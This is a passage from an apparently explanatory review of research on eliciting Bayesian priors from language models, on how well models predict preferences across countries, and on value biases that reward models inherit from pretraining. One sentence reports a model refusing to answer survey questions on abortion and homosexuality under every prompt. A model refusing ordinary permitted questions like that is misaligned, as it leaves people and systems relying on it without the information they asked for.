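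Suppose a model guesses 30 per cent with a range from 26 to 34, and q is 2.5. The range is 8 points wide, and multiplying that by q gives 20, so the corrected range extends 20 points either side of the guess, from 10 to 50. This correction brought ranges close to the intended accuracy in studies by Hobor and colleagues and by Epstein and colleagues. But it stretches every range by the same factor, so it doesn't help identify the inaccurate guesses. The model's own confidence doesn't help much either, since Renda and colleagues found it only weakly related to accuracy.

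### When a guess helps

The more overconfident a prior is, the longer a wrong guess harms the estimate. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) shows this with a short calculation for a single coefficient, assuming uncorrelated features. Let d be the error in the prior's guess, t² the prior's stated variance, and s² the noise variance of each of n observations.

With a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, the estimate comes from the data alone and has an expected squared error of s²/n. With an informative prior, the estimate is a weighted average of the guess and the data, and the data have the weight

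w = n t² / (s² + n t²)

The error in the guess contributes (1 − w)² d² to the expected squared error, and the noise contributes w² s²/n. Together they come to

(s⁴ d² + n s² t⁴) / (s² + n t²)²

The informative prior is at least as good as the flat one if this is no more than s²/n. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

n (d² − 2t²) ≤ s²

If d² is at most 2t², this holds for any amount of data. The guess may therefore be wrong by up to about 1.4 of its stated standard deviations without ever making the estimate worse on average. If d² is larger, the prior helps only up to

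n* = s² / (d² − 2t²)

With s² = 1, d² = 0.5 and t² = 0.2, the crossover n* is 1 / (0.5 − 0.4) = 10. After five observations, the expected squared error is 0.175 with the prior and 0.2 without it. After twenty, it is 0.052 with the prior and 0.05 without it, so this prior does little harm after the crossover. An overconfident prior with the same guess but t² = 0.05 stops helping after two observations. After twenty, its expected squared error is about 0.14, nearly three times the error from the data alone.

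A flat prior is a weak baseline, though. Statisticians who know little about a problem usually centre each coefficient's prior on zero. A language model's prior with the same variance is better only if its centre is closer to the true value than zero is.

### The audit

Zou and Liu tested priors from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They described a data set and its features in words and asked each model for a guess and a standard deviation for every coefficient. They then drew 100 small training sets and compared the resulting predictions with those from several strong classical priors centred on zero. Some of these classical priors use the training data to estimate how far the coefficients are likely to be from zero.

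The table shows the average prediction error with 20 training examples. The first California data set combines real house features with coefficients that the researchers fixed in advance.

| Data | Best classical prior | Language model's prior | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California housing, fixed coefficients | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes progression | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
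| California housing, real | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

Only the New York result is a clear success, and even there the advantage of the language model's prior fell to 2.2 per cent with 50 examples and was gone by 100. On the California data with fixed coefficients, the advantage was gone by 35 examples. The bad result on the real California data came from a few extreme houses. For houses within the range of the training data, the language model's prior was slightly better than any classical prior.

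The New York data matter most because they cover 1,434 sales between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after both models were trained, so neither could have memorised them. The models could still have learned from older text that larger houses cost more, but a prior is supposed to contain that kind of knowledge.

Zou and Liu also hid the feature names. Claude then guessed zero for every coefficient, with a standard deviation of one, and Gemini guessed at or near zero on all 28 problems. The models' useful information therefore came from the names and descriptions. When they used neutral names and attached the New York descriptions to the wrong columns, Gemini's guesses followed the descriptions in all 20 arrangements, and its prior became harmful. With meaningful names, shuffling the descriptions barely changed Gemini's guesses on 17 of the 28 problems.

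In another test, Gemini gave priors for three problems from physics and economics, such as the pressure drop along a pipe. The prompt described the situation but not the formula. Gemini got the direction of every real effect right and gave exactly zero to every irrelevant variable, but got the sizes of the effects wrong.

As an outside check, Zou and Liu selected 18 more problems by a rule written in advance. Gemini's prior beat the best classical prior by 1.7 to 7.4 per cent on six of them and was worse by 8.8 to 57 per cent on four. The two priors performed about equally on the other eight. Two of the four failures involved artificial data whose descriptions didn't match how the data had been generated, so those two may overstate the risk on real problems. Most of these tests used the smaller model, and Claude supplied only three answers for each of five data sets.

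### Asking twenty times

The average of 20 answers from Gemini was no closer to the truth than a single answer. Zou and Liu found that errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and answers pooled from both companies' models.

Much of the shared error arose because the models mostly gave each feature's effect on its own, while a coefficient is the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. Houses with more bedrooms tend to be more expensive, largely because they are bigger, but among houses of the same size an extra bedroom may add little to the price or even lower it. On the California data with fixed coefficients, this mismatch accounted for 97 per cent of the squared error. Telling the model to hold the other features fixed, and showing it how they were correlated, hardly helped on the real California data.

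Treating such answers as independent produces false certainty. Suppose the true coefficient is β and every answer contains the same bias b plus its own random error with variance v:

answerₖ = β + b + errorₖ

Suppose each of the language model's answers estimates β with bias b and variance v. A statistician who believes the answers are independent and unbiased will average K of them and report a variance of v/K. But the average converges to β + b as K grows, and its expected squared error is b² + v/K, which never falls below b².

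If b = 0.5 and v = 0.25, the 95 per cent range around one answer contains the truth about 83 per cent of the time. The range around the average of 25 answers is a fifth as wide and contains the truth about 0.1 per cent of the time. Gemini's real answers showed a similar pattern. As the number of answers rose from one to 20, the share of true diabetes coefficients inside the pooled 90 per cent ranges fell from 76 to 10 per cent, and the share for California fell from 42 per cent to zero.

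Zou and Liu recommend averaging the answers' stated variances and adding the variance between their guesses. The resulting range doesn't shrink just because the model is asked more times, but it can still be too narrow if the answers agree on something false.

### More favourable results

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, had reported much larger benefits. Their system prompts a language model for a prior with 100 different wordings and combines the answers into a mixture, which preserves the spread between them. At every training set size, on one artificial and five medical prediction tasks, priors from the best of three language models did better than a standard prior centred on zero.

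Their most convincing result uses private data that no language model had seen. Home sensors recorded the sleep, bathroom visits and other activity of people with dementia, and clinicians tested urine samples for infection. With a language model's prior, the system needed only about 15 labelled examples to match its best accuracy without one, so it reached that accuracy 220 days earlier in the study. This greatly reduces the work for a hospital that has to collect every label from a patient.

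However, Capstick and colleagues compared AutoElicit's priors with a standard prior whose variance was fixed at one. On the diabetes data, which both papers used, Zou and Liu found that Claude's prior reduced the error by 13 per cent compared with that fixed prior, but by only 0.8 per cent compared with a classical prior that took its variance from the data. Part of AutoElicit's benefit may therefore come from using a narrower prior rather than from the language model's medical knowledge.

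*Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) reports similar results. The models got the directions of associations right, but their moderately informative priors were often so confident that they conflicted with the data.

In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) compared language models' priors with those that six psychologists had earlier given for the typical sizes of effects and correlations in their fields. Most of the models predicted small effects, of about 0.2 to 0.25 on a standard scale, while GPT-4 predicted effects of around 0.5. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the psychologists'. Asking a model to play an expert in a particular field made no noticeable difference.

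Selby and colleagues also asked the models for Beta priors over 25 proportions in areas such as health care and marketing. In a Beta prior, α + β is roughly the number of observations the prior is worth. Someone who gives α = 6 and β = 4 is about as confident as if they had seen ten cases, six of them positive. The models' confidence depended more on the model than on the question. GPT models were consistently more confident than Llama models, and Mistral 7B sometimes gave an α of 1,000 or more.

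A final test covered December weather in 25 cities. Some priors would have saved a forecaster several days of observations, but many conflicted with the records so badly that two observations, the minimum, were enough to predict better than the prior. Selby and colleagues showed that general models can produce usable numerical priors, which few people had tried to obtain before, but their results give little reason to trust the stated confidence.

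### Priors inferred from answers

The prior elicited from a model may differ from the one implied by its other answers. Capstick and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make predictions directly and worked out which coefficients would explain them. When the model was given no data, these coefficients were often close to zero, although prompting the same model for priors produced informative ones.

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) recovered implied priors with a method that psychologists use on people. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again about a man of that age. They repeated this process to form 100 chains of 12 rounds each.

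The method works if each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior. Let h be a lifespan and d an age. If lifespans at the start of a round follow the prior P(h), the ages follow the matching distribution P(d), and the next lifespans h′ follow

Σ P(h′ | d) P(d) = P(h′)

where the sum covers all ages. The prior therefore reproduces itself, and a chain that starts elsewhere should drift towards it.

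For lifespans, film takings, baking times and similar quantities, GPT-4's most common values matched those of people in earlier experiments, though its priors were often narrower than theirs. GPT-4 was more accurate than people about how long pharaohs reigned, which people overestimate. In another task, GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein affects a gene. The prior elicited from it predicted its later judgements slightly better than a uniform prior on three of four measures.

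These results suggest that a model contains reasonable human expectations even when it states its confidence badly. But the method assumes that the model updates correctly, and many models in the flight task hardly updated. If GPT-4's answers aren't draws from a posterior, the chains may converge to something other than its prior.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, instead infer priors from the probabilities a model gives to possible answers. In one test, they showed small open models random letters and asked how many places a cipher had shifted them in the alphabet. The letters contained no clue, so all 26 answers were equally plausible, but each model clearly favoured some shifts, and the favoured shifts differed between models. A model that states a neutral prior may therefore still favour some possibilities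 when it has to choose.

### Using data to decide how far to trust a model

Since stated standard deviations are unreliable, Zou and Liu's remedy is to keep the model's guesses and estimate t² from the data. They choose the value that makes the observed data most probable. With uncorrelated features, this is

t² = G − s²/n, or zero if that is negative

where G is the average squared gap between the model's guesses and the estimates from the data alone. Noise would produce a gap of s²/n even if every guess were perfect, so only the excess counts against the model.

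With s² = 1 and n = 20, noise alone contributes 0.05 to G. If G is 0.06, t² is 0.01 and the model's guess has about five-sixths of the weight in the final estimate. If G is 0.55, t² is 0.5 and the guess has one-eleventh of the weight. The method needs several coefficients because the gap for a single one could easily be large or small by chance.

Zou and Liu tested how well this limits the damage by using random true coefficients, which no model could have guessed. Estimating t² from the data cut the harm about fourfold, relative to a classical prior with a variance of one. It also reduced the extra error from 17.5 to 4.3 per cent in predicting air humidity, one of the four outside problems where the language model's prior did badly. On the three data sets where the guesses helped, however, using the model's own standard deviations gave errors 0.5 to 2.5 per cent lower than estimating t²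 did.

A mixture of the language model's prior and a classical one was even safer. Bayes' rule shifts weight towards whichever prior made the observed data more probable, so the mixture includes the possibility that the model is wrong as one of its hypotheses. Across the outside tests, the mixture's error was at most 7.5 per cent above that of the better alternative. A simple rule that accepted or rejected the model's prior was up to 13.9 per cent worse, partly because it always accepted the bad prior for humidity. Capstick and colleagues similarly compare how probable the data are under each prior before choosing one.

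None of these checks can detect a bias that the model and the data share. If past discrimination lowered house prices in some areas, a model that predicts low prices there will match the sales records.

### From coefficients to preferences

The finding about repeated answers probably carries over to preferences, since the guesses would come from the same few companies' models. The ten replies that Merker and colleagues collect from GPT-5.2 about each feature may give little more information than one. GOOD can act on a list of goals after the list wins three comparisons, but a model that is wrong about the person could make the same mistake in all three.

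The confusion between separate and combined effects could also mislead a robot. A model may correctly report that drivers who take scenic routes accept longer journeys, but planning a route requires knowing how much someone values scenery when the journey time stays the same. Models seem better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size, though even their directions were sometimes no better than chance on Zou and Liu's outside problems. This favours designs like OPEN, which learns the weights from the person's answers.

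Calibrated priors are harder to elicit for preferences than for the regression coefficients in these tests, for two reasons. First, each coefficient has one true value, so a perfect prior would put all its probability there, but a prior over preferences has to describe how people differ. A model that predicts the average preference exactly could still be badly calibrated if it underestimates the variation between people, as models do when they predict survey answers. Second, the priors in the regression tests give every possible coefficient some probability, so enough data can correct any guess. If a prior covers only a list of goals written in words, data can't correct it when the person's goal is missing from the list.

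Setting trust from data is the most useful of these methods for a robot. A company could use earlier customers' answers to estimate how far off a model's guesses usually are, and start with that much doubt about the next customer. But that estimate could be too low for a customer unlike the earlier ones, and the robot would have no evidence of this before its first action.

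## Whose preferences the models predict

Researchers can test a model's predictions about preferences by comparing them with the choices many people make. The models' best result of this kind comes from the United States, where *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice between two lives better than another person's choice did.

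### Choosing between lives

The study used 28 life stories, each a few paragraphs long and covering someone's work, family, hobbies and death. In one, a folk musician tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers varied some details at random, including income and age at death, which ranged from 60 to 90. They showed people pairs of stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

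The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to match American adults by age, gender, race, education and income. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs of stories, with instructions to answer as an adult American. The human results were unpublished at the time, so the model could not have memorised them. The percentages in the table follow from the correlations, because people chose each story about half the time.

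| | Another person | GPT-5.4, direct answer | GPT-5.4, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Agreement with that choice | 61% | 66% | 68% |

Part of the model's advantage comes from its consistency. When people saw the same pair of lives again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74 per cent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people behaved as if they answered at random 30 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.4 answering directly. With this noise removed, 80 per cent of Americans prefer the same life in an average pair. GPT-5.4 correctly inferred the majority's preference in an estimated 86 per cent of pairs when it answered directly and 92 per cent when it reasoned first, though both estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

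When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it also came fairly close on how much income people would give up for a longer life. It valued longevity 44 per cent more highly than people did, a difference that could be due to chance. With reasoning, it overvalued longevity by 126 per cent, even though it predicted individual choices better. As in the regression tests, the model predicted the direction of each effect more reliably than its size.

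### The typical answer and the spread

A model can beat another person at this task without knowing anything about how people differ. Suppose that 80 people in 100 prefer the first of two lives. Someone who always guesses the first life is right 80 per cent of the time. A person picked at random agrees with another only 68 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If p is the majority's share, the advantage of always guessing the majority's choice is

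p − (p² + (1 − p)²) = (2p − 1)(1 − p)

which is never negative when p is at least one half. Knowing which life most people prefer is therefore enough to do at least as well as another person.

A prior must also represent how many people prefer the other life. Abdel Haq and colleagues separately checked the probabilities that an older model, GPT-4o, gave its choices. The median probability of its preferred story was about 93 per cent. That number measures how firmly the model chooses, but a designer could easily mistake it for the share of people who agree.

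The mistake would matter to someone in the minority. If this person answers about as reliably as the people in the study, they state their true preference 85 per cent of the time, so each answer stating the minority preference multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. One such answer raises the probability of the minority preference to 59 per cent if the robot starts with an 80/20 split between the majority and minority preferences, but only to 30 per cent if it starts with 93/7.

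Telling GPT-5.4 more about each person hardly helped. The researchers first added the person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as how important a long life was to them. With all this information, the correlation with people's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for direct answers but fell from 0.36 to 0.33 with reasoning. The model changed many of its choices, but the changes didn't bring them closer to people's choices.

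Some of this may be due to limits in the information. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites earlier research in which traits such as age, gender and education explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in people's answers to most subjective tasks. This explanation is weaker for the attitude questions, which were about the same trade-offs as the stories.

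*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that models underestimate the spread of people's answers. The paper compares twelve models with the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions about religion, family, politics and morality. When told to answer as someone from a particular country, a model gave answers that varied much less than those of the country's people.

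They tried replacing the country's name with descriptions of real respondents' values. To simulate Moldova, for example, they sampled Moldovans from the survey, turned some of each person's answers into a written description, and had the model answer other questions as that person. This made the predicted national averages more accurate for most combinations of model and country, with the largest gains in countries such as Ghana. The answers became more varied, but still varied much less than people's.

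The usual way to spread out a model's probabilities is to raise its temperature, T, which replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales. On a scale of ordered answers, this also tends to pull the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore add a correction:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ)

where rₖ is the value of answer k, and β is chosen so that the average stays the same. The table shows an invented example on a five-point scale, with probabilities in per cent, rounded.

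| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 1 | 1 | 4 | 90 | 4 | 3.95 |
| With T = 2 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 61 | 13 | 3.68 |
| With T = 2 and the correction | 2 | 3 | 10 | 65 | 19 | 3.95 |

The researchers set the temperature for each question using human answers to the other questions, which brought the spread of the model's answers much closer to the spread of the human answers. A company could do the same for a robot's prior if it had survey answers from the people the robot will serve. But the method doesn't correct a wrong average, and Abels and colleagues warn that better predictions for a population don't imply better predictions for individuals.

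### Advice in ten countries

Everyone in the life-story study was American, and models may predict Americans unusually well. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or question a doctor. The questions were in English or the main language of one of ten countries, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India".

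Two other language models rated the 840 replies from 1, strongly collectivist, to 5, strongly individualist. Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for each country's values, taken from the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey score. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at +1.85, and was +0.82 for India. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey score, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes in the training data.

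These gaps are much less informative than they look, because the survey scores seem to come from the wrong questions. The audit takes its scores for authority from item Q71 and its score for women's careers from Q75. According to the catalogue entries for the World Values Survey (2024) in the United States and the World Values Survey (2023) in China, Q71 is about confidence in the government and Q75 is about confidence in universities. The scores also fit those subjects better. For example, the audit rates Germany as more collectivist than Nigeria on women's careers.

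The audit's items for divorce and obedience also look doubtful. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026), which used the same survey, groups the item for divorce with questions about traditional authority and the item for obedience with questions about gender equality. That leaves only the religion item, which the audit used for two of the ten dilemmas.

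The scaling of the scores is also suspect. Several countries score exactly 1 or 5, which the audit attributes to their average lying at the end of the answer scale. That could happen only if every respondent gave the same extreme answer. More likely, the calculation stretched each scale to fit the highest and lowest countries, which would exaggerate the differences between countries.

The ratings of the advice don't depend on the survey items. Adding the gaps back to the survey scores for each dilemma gives an average rating of about 3.9 for Nigeria, 3.7 for Japan and 3.0 for India. The survey scores for Nigeria and Japan are 2.1 and 4.1, so most of the difference between those countries' gaps comes from the survey scores. A special stereotype about Japan isn't needed to explain the reversal there. Nigeria's rating may be too high, because a third of its questions were in English and didn't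 name a country, so nothing in them indicated that the user was Nigerian.

Even with the right survey items, advice would be an awkward measure of a prior because the people in the dilemmas often say what they want. For example, the woman whose husband expects her to stop working says, "I do not want to give up my career." A model that supports her may be responding to her stated wish, whatever its prior about other women in her country. To isolate the prior, an audit would need dilemmas in which the person hasn't revealed a preference.

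### Naming the country

A July 2026 study by Wedgwood and colleagues tests more directly whether a model can predict what people in a country think. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and Spanish in Mexico. They tried three ways of naming the country: saying that the user came from there, telling the model to answer as if it came from there, and asking how someone from there would answer.

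They measured the distance between the model's answer and the distribution of human answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt reduced that distance compared with a prompt in English that named no country.

| Model | User is from the country | Model answers as if from the country | Model predicts someone from the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
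| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −2% | 6% | 11% |

Naming the country therefore only partly corrects the models' answers, and a passing mention of where the user lives helps least for three of the four models. A designer who wants a prior for Jordanian users should ask the model to predict what Jordanians would say, because telling it only that the user is Jordanian doesn't make clear whether it should adjust its answer.

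The percentages understate how well the models predict the typical answer, because the method compares a single answer with a whole distribution. If 60 per cent of a country says yes and 40 per cent says no, even the best single answer is 0.4 away from that distribution. A model that gave the majority answer to every question would still show a large gap. Asking the models to estimate the percentage of people giving each answer would have distinguished errors in the average from a failure to reproduce the spread. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite earlier work in which models described a group's range of opinions more accurately than they reproduced it by giving one answer at a time.

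The improvement was greatest in countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and on questions about religion. It was small or negative in Britain, Canada and the United States, where the corrections needed were subtler. Questions about trust in institutions were difficult everywhere. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in India than the survey found, and failed to predict the unusually high trust in China. Such a model might guess reasonably well whether a household prays, but poorly whether it would trust a public hospital or a government website.

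Using a model developed for the user's country doesn't reliably improve predictions. In Wedgwood and colleagues' tests, an Arabic model's predictions moved slightly away from the answers of people in Arabic-speaking countries. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model on 63 groups defined by country, sex, age and education. None of the models did best on its home country, and the Chinese one did worst on Chinese people. It was the smallest of the three, which may partly explain this.

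They then trained the models further on survey answers from the five groups that each model predicted worst. For the Polish model, this reduced the error by 16.8 per cent and improved the predictions for all five groups. Its worst predictions were for older Americans before the training and for older Chinese people afterwards. Someone who checked only the five training groups would have seen the improvement but missed this shift.

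### How much comes from the questionnaire

These results all depend on treating a model's survey answers as a stable property of the model. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested this with ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression. All ten models that answered enough questions landed in the self-expression half, including four developed in China. This agrees with earlier studies that place language models near Western countries.

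The exact positions were much less reliable. A friendlier or more combative prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as the distance between some countries. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(variation between repeated runs + variation between prompts) / variation between models

In 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent), the ratio exceeded 1, meaning that a single model's answers varied more across runs and prompts than the average answers varied across models.

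They conclude that the Western clustering reflects the short English questionnaire and its reduction to two dimensions more than it reflects training data. But a high ratio doesn't show that the clustering isn't real. Suppose people rate abortion from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). If every model answers between 8 and 10 while a country's average is 3, the models differ so little that ordinary noise can push the ratio above 1. The questionnaire then can't be used to rank the models, but all of them are still far from that country's average.

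Nguyen and Ahmad also asked all their questions in English, so they couldn't test whether English caused the clustering. Wedgwood and colleagues used seven languages and found that changing the language without naming a country barely improved the match with people's answers. The match got slightly worse for two of the four models and clearly worse for a third. This is evidence against English prompts being the main cause of the clustering.

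Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in five leading models of the time. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also optimised prompts to make the models answer like people from 15 countries, but the models' answers were still 1.94 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Part of this gap may come from comparing a model's individual choices with national averages, which naturally lie close together.

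Their clearest example concerns a well-known claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. When Khan and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people in two countries, it favoured some countries. When they also let it state no preference, it did so every time, for all 11 countries. A robot designer who elicits weights by making a model pick one option from each pair could create preferences in the same way. GOOD avoids this problem by allowing ties.

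The life-story study also used a forced choice, and story order affected GPT-5.4's direct answers about five times as strongly as people's, in the opposite direction. But people faced the same forced choice on the same randomly ordered pairs, and the model still predicted their choices well. Having people's answers to compare with the model's makes the study better evidence than a questionnaire given only to a model.

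Some findings hold up despite these objections, and Khan and colleagues don't conclude that such measurements are worthless. Models' default answers lean towards Western, self-expressive values across many developers, prompts and sets of questions. Naming a country in the prompt moves the answers part of the way towards those of its people, mostly on conspicuous subjects such as religion. The evidence doesn't support precise claims about how far a particular model's answers are from those of people in Nigeria or Japan.

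A model can predict the same answer for nearly everyone in a country under one prompt and a different answer under another. Averaging over prompts would make its predictions more varied, but the variation would come from the wording and needn't match how people differ. One of Nguyen and Ahmad's models also refused to answer questions about abortion and homosexuality under all 30 prompts, so a robot relying on it would have no prior on subjects that divide people sharply.

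### What a written list allows

A list of goals written by a designer also reflects the designer's culture, and it can be far narrower than a model's predictions. Someone who has always lived alone might list household goals without considering that a grandparent may decide what happens in the kitchen. A language model's training text at least includes descriptions of such households, so the model could add that possibility if the system prompted it to.

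The advantage of a list is that other people can read it and object. The errors in the advice audit can be found because Jeripity Venkata published the number of every survey item, so anyone can look up Q75 and see that it concerns universities. To check the choices, Jeripity Venkata had asked GPT-4o to match the dilemmas with the same five variables, and reported substantial agreement. But this tested whether the topics suited the dilemmas, and couldn't show that an item number belonged to a different topic.

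A researcher can't look up the assumptions about a Nigerian household built into GPT-5.4 in the same way, and has to question the model instead. The answer may change with the wording, the order of the options or the version of the model. Reading the model's replies in conversation isn't enough either, because each may sound reasonable even if they are all biased in the same direction.

A company could make a model's prior easier to dispute by eliciting it in advance. It could ask the model, using several wordings, for the probabilities of common household goals, compare them with local survey answers, and publish them with any corrections. Residents could then object to specific probabilities, as they could with a designer's list. This would work for a few hundred common situations, but not for goals the model generates while the robot is in use. Readers would also find it easier to challenge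 a published probability than to notice a missing goal.

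## Value differences that reward models inherit from pretraining

A reward model is built from a pretrained language model, so it favours some answers before it learns from any human comparison. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured how long those initial preferences last.

### Scoring every word

Their method comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, an earlier study in which Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every entry in its vocabulary. The entries are words and fragments of words, about 128,000 for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

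One developer trained two of these reward models on the same comparisons, one starting from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to spellings of "love", and the Llama-based model to spellings of "freedom". The Llama-based model gave "freedom" 3.36 and "love" 2.28. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, it predicts that people would choose "freedom" about 75 per cent of the time, while the Gemma-based model predicts that they would choose "love" at least 62 per cent of the time. These figures depend on spelling, though. The Llama-based model gave "LOVE" 3.25, and "freedom" would win against that spelling only 53 per cent of the time.

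The researchers in the 2026 study used two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list has agency words ("freedom", "success", "ability"), which concern a person's own goals, and the other has communion words ("love", "friendship"), which concern relationships. The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared how highly each reward model ranked the words on the two lists.

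In answer to the positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. If the rankings followed a bell curve, a random ranking from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time.

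Llama-based reward models lean towards agency only relative to Gemma-based ones. On average, their ten highest-scoring words included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models.

The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, which shows that the reward models weren't simply giving certain words high scores whatever the question. In a second list, made up of five categories of moral terms, only the care category clearly reversed. Words about authority, for example, ranked higher with Llama for both kinds of question.

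A comparison of ten existing reward models can't isolate the effect of the base model, because the models also differ in other ways. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. In the 2025 analysis, similar benchmark rank also explained similarity in reward models' scores far better than a shared base model did. The 2026 study addresses this problem with two further tests.

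### The reward that separates two language models

The first test measured the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B themselves give to each word as an answer, without using the reward models. The same split appeared in both the versions trained as assistants and the base models trained only to predict text. At least part of the difference therefore exists before any training on human comparisons.

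Christian and colleagues also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Suppose developers train a model π₁ to earn a reward r, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The ideal result is a model π₂ with

π₂(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

where x is the question, y is the answer and β sets how strongly the reward counts. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(βr) in place of the likelihood. Solving for the reward gives

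r(x, y) = (1/β) × log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a question. The formula works even if nobody trained π₂ from π₁. For any two language models, it gives an implicit reward, the reward that would turn one into the other.

The log ratio can be very large for answers that neither model would give, so the researchers multiplied it by the average of the two models' probabilities. The table shows why, using invented numbers and β = 1.

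| Answer | Gemma's probability | Llama's probability | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| Love | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A stray code symbol | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | almost 0 |

To check the weighted score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". Using the score, they correctly identified all ten words as the main change.

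In the comparison between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of any word and "Love" had the lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). The gap generally grew with model size, so the small size of the Llama-based reward models doesn't explain the split.

This test is better evidence about those two words than about agency and communion in general. Llama also scored the fragments "Friend" and "Har" highly, and these are probably the beginnings of "Friendship" and "Harmony", which are both about relationships.

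### How many comparisons it takes

For the second test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. Some runs used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 from another.

In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, and then stopped narrowing. As it narrowed, the Gemma-based model's scores rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "decision".

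Runs with more comparisons ended with smaller gaps, whichever collection the comparisons came from. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, but that figure applies only to this pair. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. After 106,000 comparisons it still differed from both of the others, and in the Skywork run its gap seemed to widen.

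The developer of the "freedom" and "love" models also trained two reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and a large gap remained between those too. However, the training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's values. Ordinary training on the same number of comparisons might therefore still close the gap.

The researchers acknowledge that single words limit the questions they can ask, though in the 2025 study longer high-scoring answers showed similar patterns. Their training runs also covered only small models and two dimensions of value, agency and communion. Larger reward models or other values might need more comparisons.

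### What the comparisons are about

The number of comparisons that involve a given value may matter more than the total number of comparisons. Someone who chooses the clearer of two explanations of a spreadsheet formula reveals almost nothing about whether they value freedom more than love.

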